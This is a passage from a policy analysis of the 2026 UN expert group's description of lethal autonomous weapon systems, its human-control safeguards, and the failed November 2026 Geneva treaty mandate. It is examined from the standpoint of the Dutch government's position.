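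In den Bosch removed the paragraph on this subject on 3 September 2026. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. The matter could return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. As chair, in den Bosch had good reasons for the deletion, but the resulting text was further from his own government's position than the draft had been.

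### The description of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technological components "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target without its operator intervening, and to do so "in a way that results in loss of life". The legal scholar Aurel Sari analyses the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

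The table compares it with the councils' definition and the Dutch submission.

| Feature | Councils, 2015 | Dutch government, April 2024 | Expert group, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The weapon selects and engages targets | The weapon selects targets and applies force, even if a human gives nominal input | The system is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target |
| Criteria | People have set them beforehand | Not required; weapons that can change their own task are a subcategory | Not required, but a weapon with human-set criteria still counts |
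| Human decision to deploy | Required | Reduced to "after being activated" | Not mentioned |
| Attack cannot be stopped | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Place of human control | The whole targeting process | The weapon's life cycle | The use of the weapon and its life cycle |

In den Bosch put several understandings on record shortly before the group adopted the report, and they appear in a United Nations transcript. The words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so a system's intended purpose and main function do not affect whether it qualifies. A Goalkeeper in automatic mode probably qualifies because it can engage a crewed aircraft by itself, even though its task is to destroy missiles and its crew can stop it.

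He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The description does not exclude a system that picks its own targets within a category. The councils garbled this distinction in 2015 when they wrote "types" of targets instead of "groups". Missiles that a crew fires at one column of tanks they have identified would presumably fall outside the description, but the same missiles sent to look for any tank in a valley fall within it.

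On the criteria, the Dutch view of 2015 has prevailed in substance. Under Italy's earlier approach, the Harpy would have counted as "highly automated" and fallen outside any rules on autonomous weapons. When in den Bosch put the word "identify" back into the text in December 2025, some states feared that it would narrow the description. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that he addressed this by adding a sentence stating that a weapon still counts as an autonomous weapon if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. His explanation of September 2026 keeps that principle, so the Harpy counts.

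But the councils, unlike the group, required that humans set the criteria. The group's category therefore covers both the Harpy and weapons that create their own criteria, whereas the councils needed a separate class for the latter.

*A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (Article 36, 2024) reproduces the July 2024 draft, which described a weapon that can select and engage a target "after activation". Those words were gone by December 2025. Removing them matters less than removing the human decision from a rule about control, because a description of a weapon does not authorise anyone to use it. The removal also has the advantage that nobody could argue that a weapon that started its own attacks was too autonomous to fit the definition, so it would be subject to the same prohibitions as any other autonomous weapon.

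The group did not adopt the **abort condition** either. The December 2025 draft lists the ability to stop a weapon as a safeguard. States should make sure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The ability to stop a weapon belongs among the safeguards, and putting it there avoids the conflict between the councils' 2021 criteria and their definition. But the "and/or" is lenient, because it may allow a weapon that people cannot stop. The radar-hunting munition might qualify because it drops into the sea when its time is up, but that would not have saved the crew who surrendered halfway through its flight.

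Sari's main criticism concerns which components count as part of a weapon system, a question the councils never considered. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", so a part belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch maintained that "operating together" means the same thing, but Sari doubts this. In a network, one sensor may detect a possible target, software elsewhere may validate it, and the nearest weapon may attack, in a combination that changes from one attack to the next. Sensors and analytical software might then count as parts of a weapon system merely because they can contribute to an attack, and might need an Article 36 review.

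That would be a large and perhaps unintended extension of the reviews, but it would cover some of the targeting software that the 2015 definition leaves out. If software picks the missile boat and a munition only flies to the coordinates, the councils' definition does not cover the munition, because the munition does not select the target. Under paragraph 25, the software and the munition together could be an autonomous weapon.

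### What states agreed about control

The final report also requires control and human judgement, and in den Bosch told the CCW states that it specifies how people exercise them. The December 2025 draft, which gives an idea of the approach, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that resemble the councils' criteria, such as limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks. Under the draft, states should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the mission. The Netherlands had suggested banning weapons designed with a similar ability, whereas the draft made preventing such changes one of several safeguards.

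The most useful prohibition in that draft concerned weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". It resembles the third type on the Dutch list, but it prohibits a use rather than a design. This is an improvement for the radar-hunting munition, because an officer could lawfully send it over an empty stretch of sea but not over the harbour town, and a reviewer would not have to approve or reject it for every location.

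The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July 2026 draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but found two serious gaps. The draft didn't ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer included a rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. Similarly, a merchant ship may be a lawful target only while it carries ammunition, unlike a missile boat, which is military by nature. The Netherlands doesn't share the ICRC's view on the first gap, but the second is relevant to the Dutch position because a commander who relies on decisions made before launch needs targets that will still be lawful when the weapon strikes.

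States agreed on the wording but still disagreed about what it requires. Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not demand constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The AIV and CAVV had argued all along that such constant control is not required. Russia went further at a preparatory meeting the following week, saying that states should decide for themselves what form control takes, but if every government may do that, the requirement excludes nothing. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

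### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The group had left the next step to the CCW review conference. By then, according to Automated Decision Research, 76 states, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from the 42 for which Brazil had spoken in September 2025. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the final report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but considered it enough to start negotiating a treaty.

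Russia, the United States and other states opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. The talks on a mandate for a binding treaty failed just before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s account, reports that the conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

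The new task goes further than the old one because states are now to write the instrument itself. From 2024 to 2026, the expert group could only formulate *elements* of one. The change counts as progress only if the governments that opposed a binding mandate in November later accept binding rules, and neither Russia nor the United States has given much reason to expect that.

The decision falls short of the binding protocol the Netherlands had called for in 2024. In den Bosch had promised the conference his support in September, both as outgoing chair and "in my national capacity", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the Netherlands was not among the seven countries that Bot Mutiny names as leading the push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and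 Panama.

The outcome also partly supports the Dutch preference for the CCW. The government had defended the forum because all the relevant military powers take part in it, and Russia, China and the United States all let a common description of autonomous weapons pass in the September report. They might never have agreed to one in a treaty negotiated elsewhere. But in November the same consensus rule allowed a few governments to block a large majority on whether the rules would be legally binding, the question that mattered most to the Dutch position.

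The description may still change, because the states agreed on it without prejudice to future understandings, and the December 2025 draft had mentioned the possible exclusion of certain types of system. The Netherlands could use this to seek an exception for the Goalkeeper and the Patriot. An exception for crew-supervised defences that fire only at incoming missiles and aircraft would be easier to justify than a return to the abort condition, which would also exempt a supervised gun that shoots at people.
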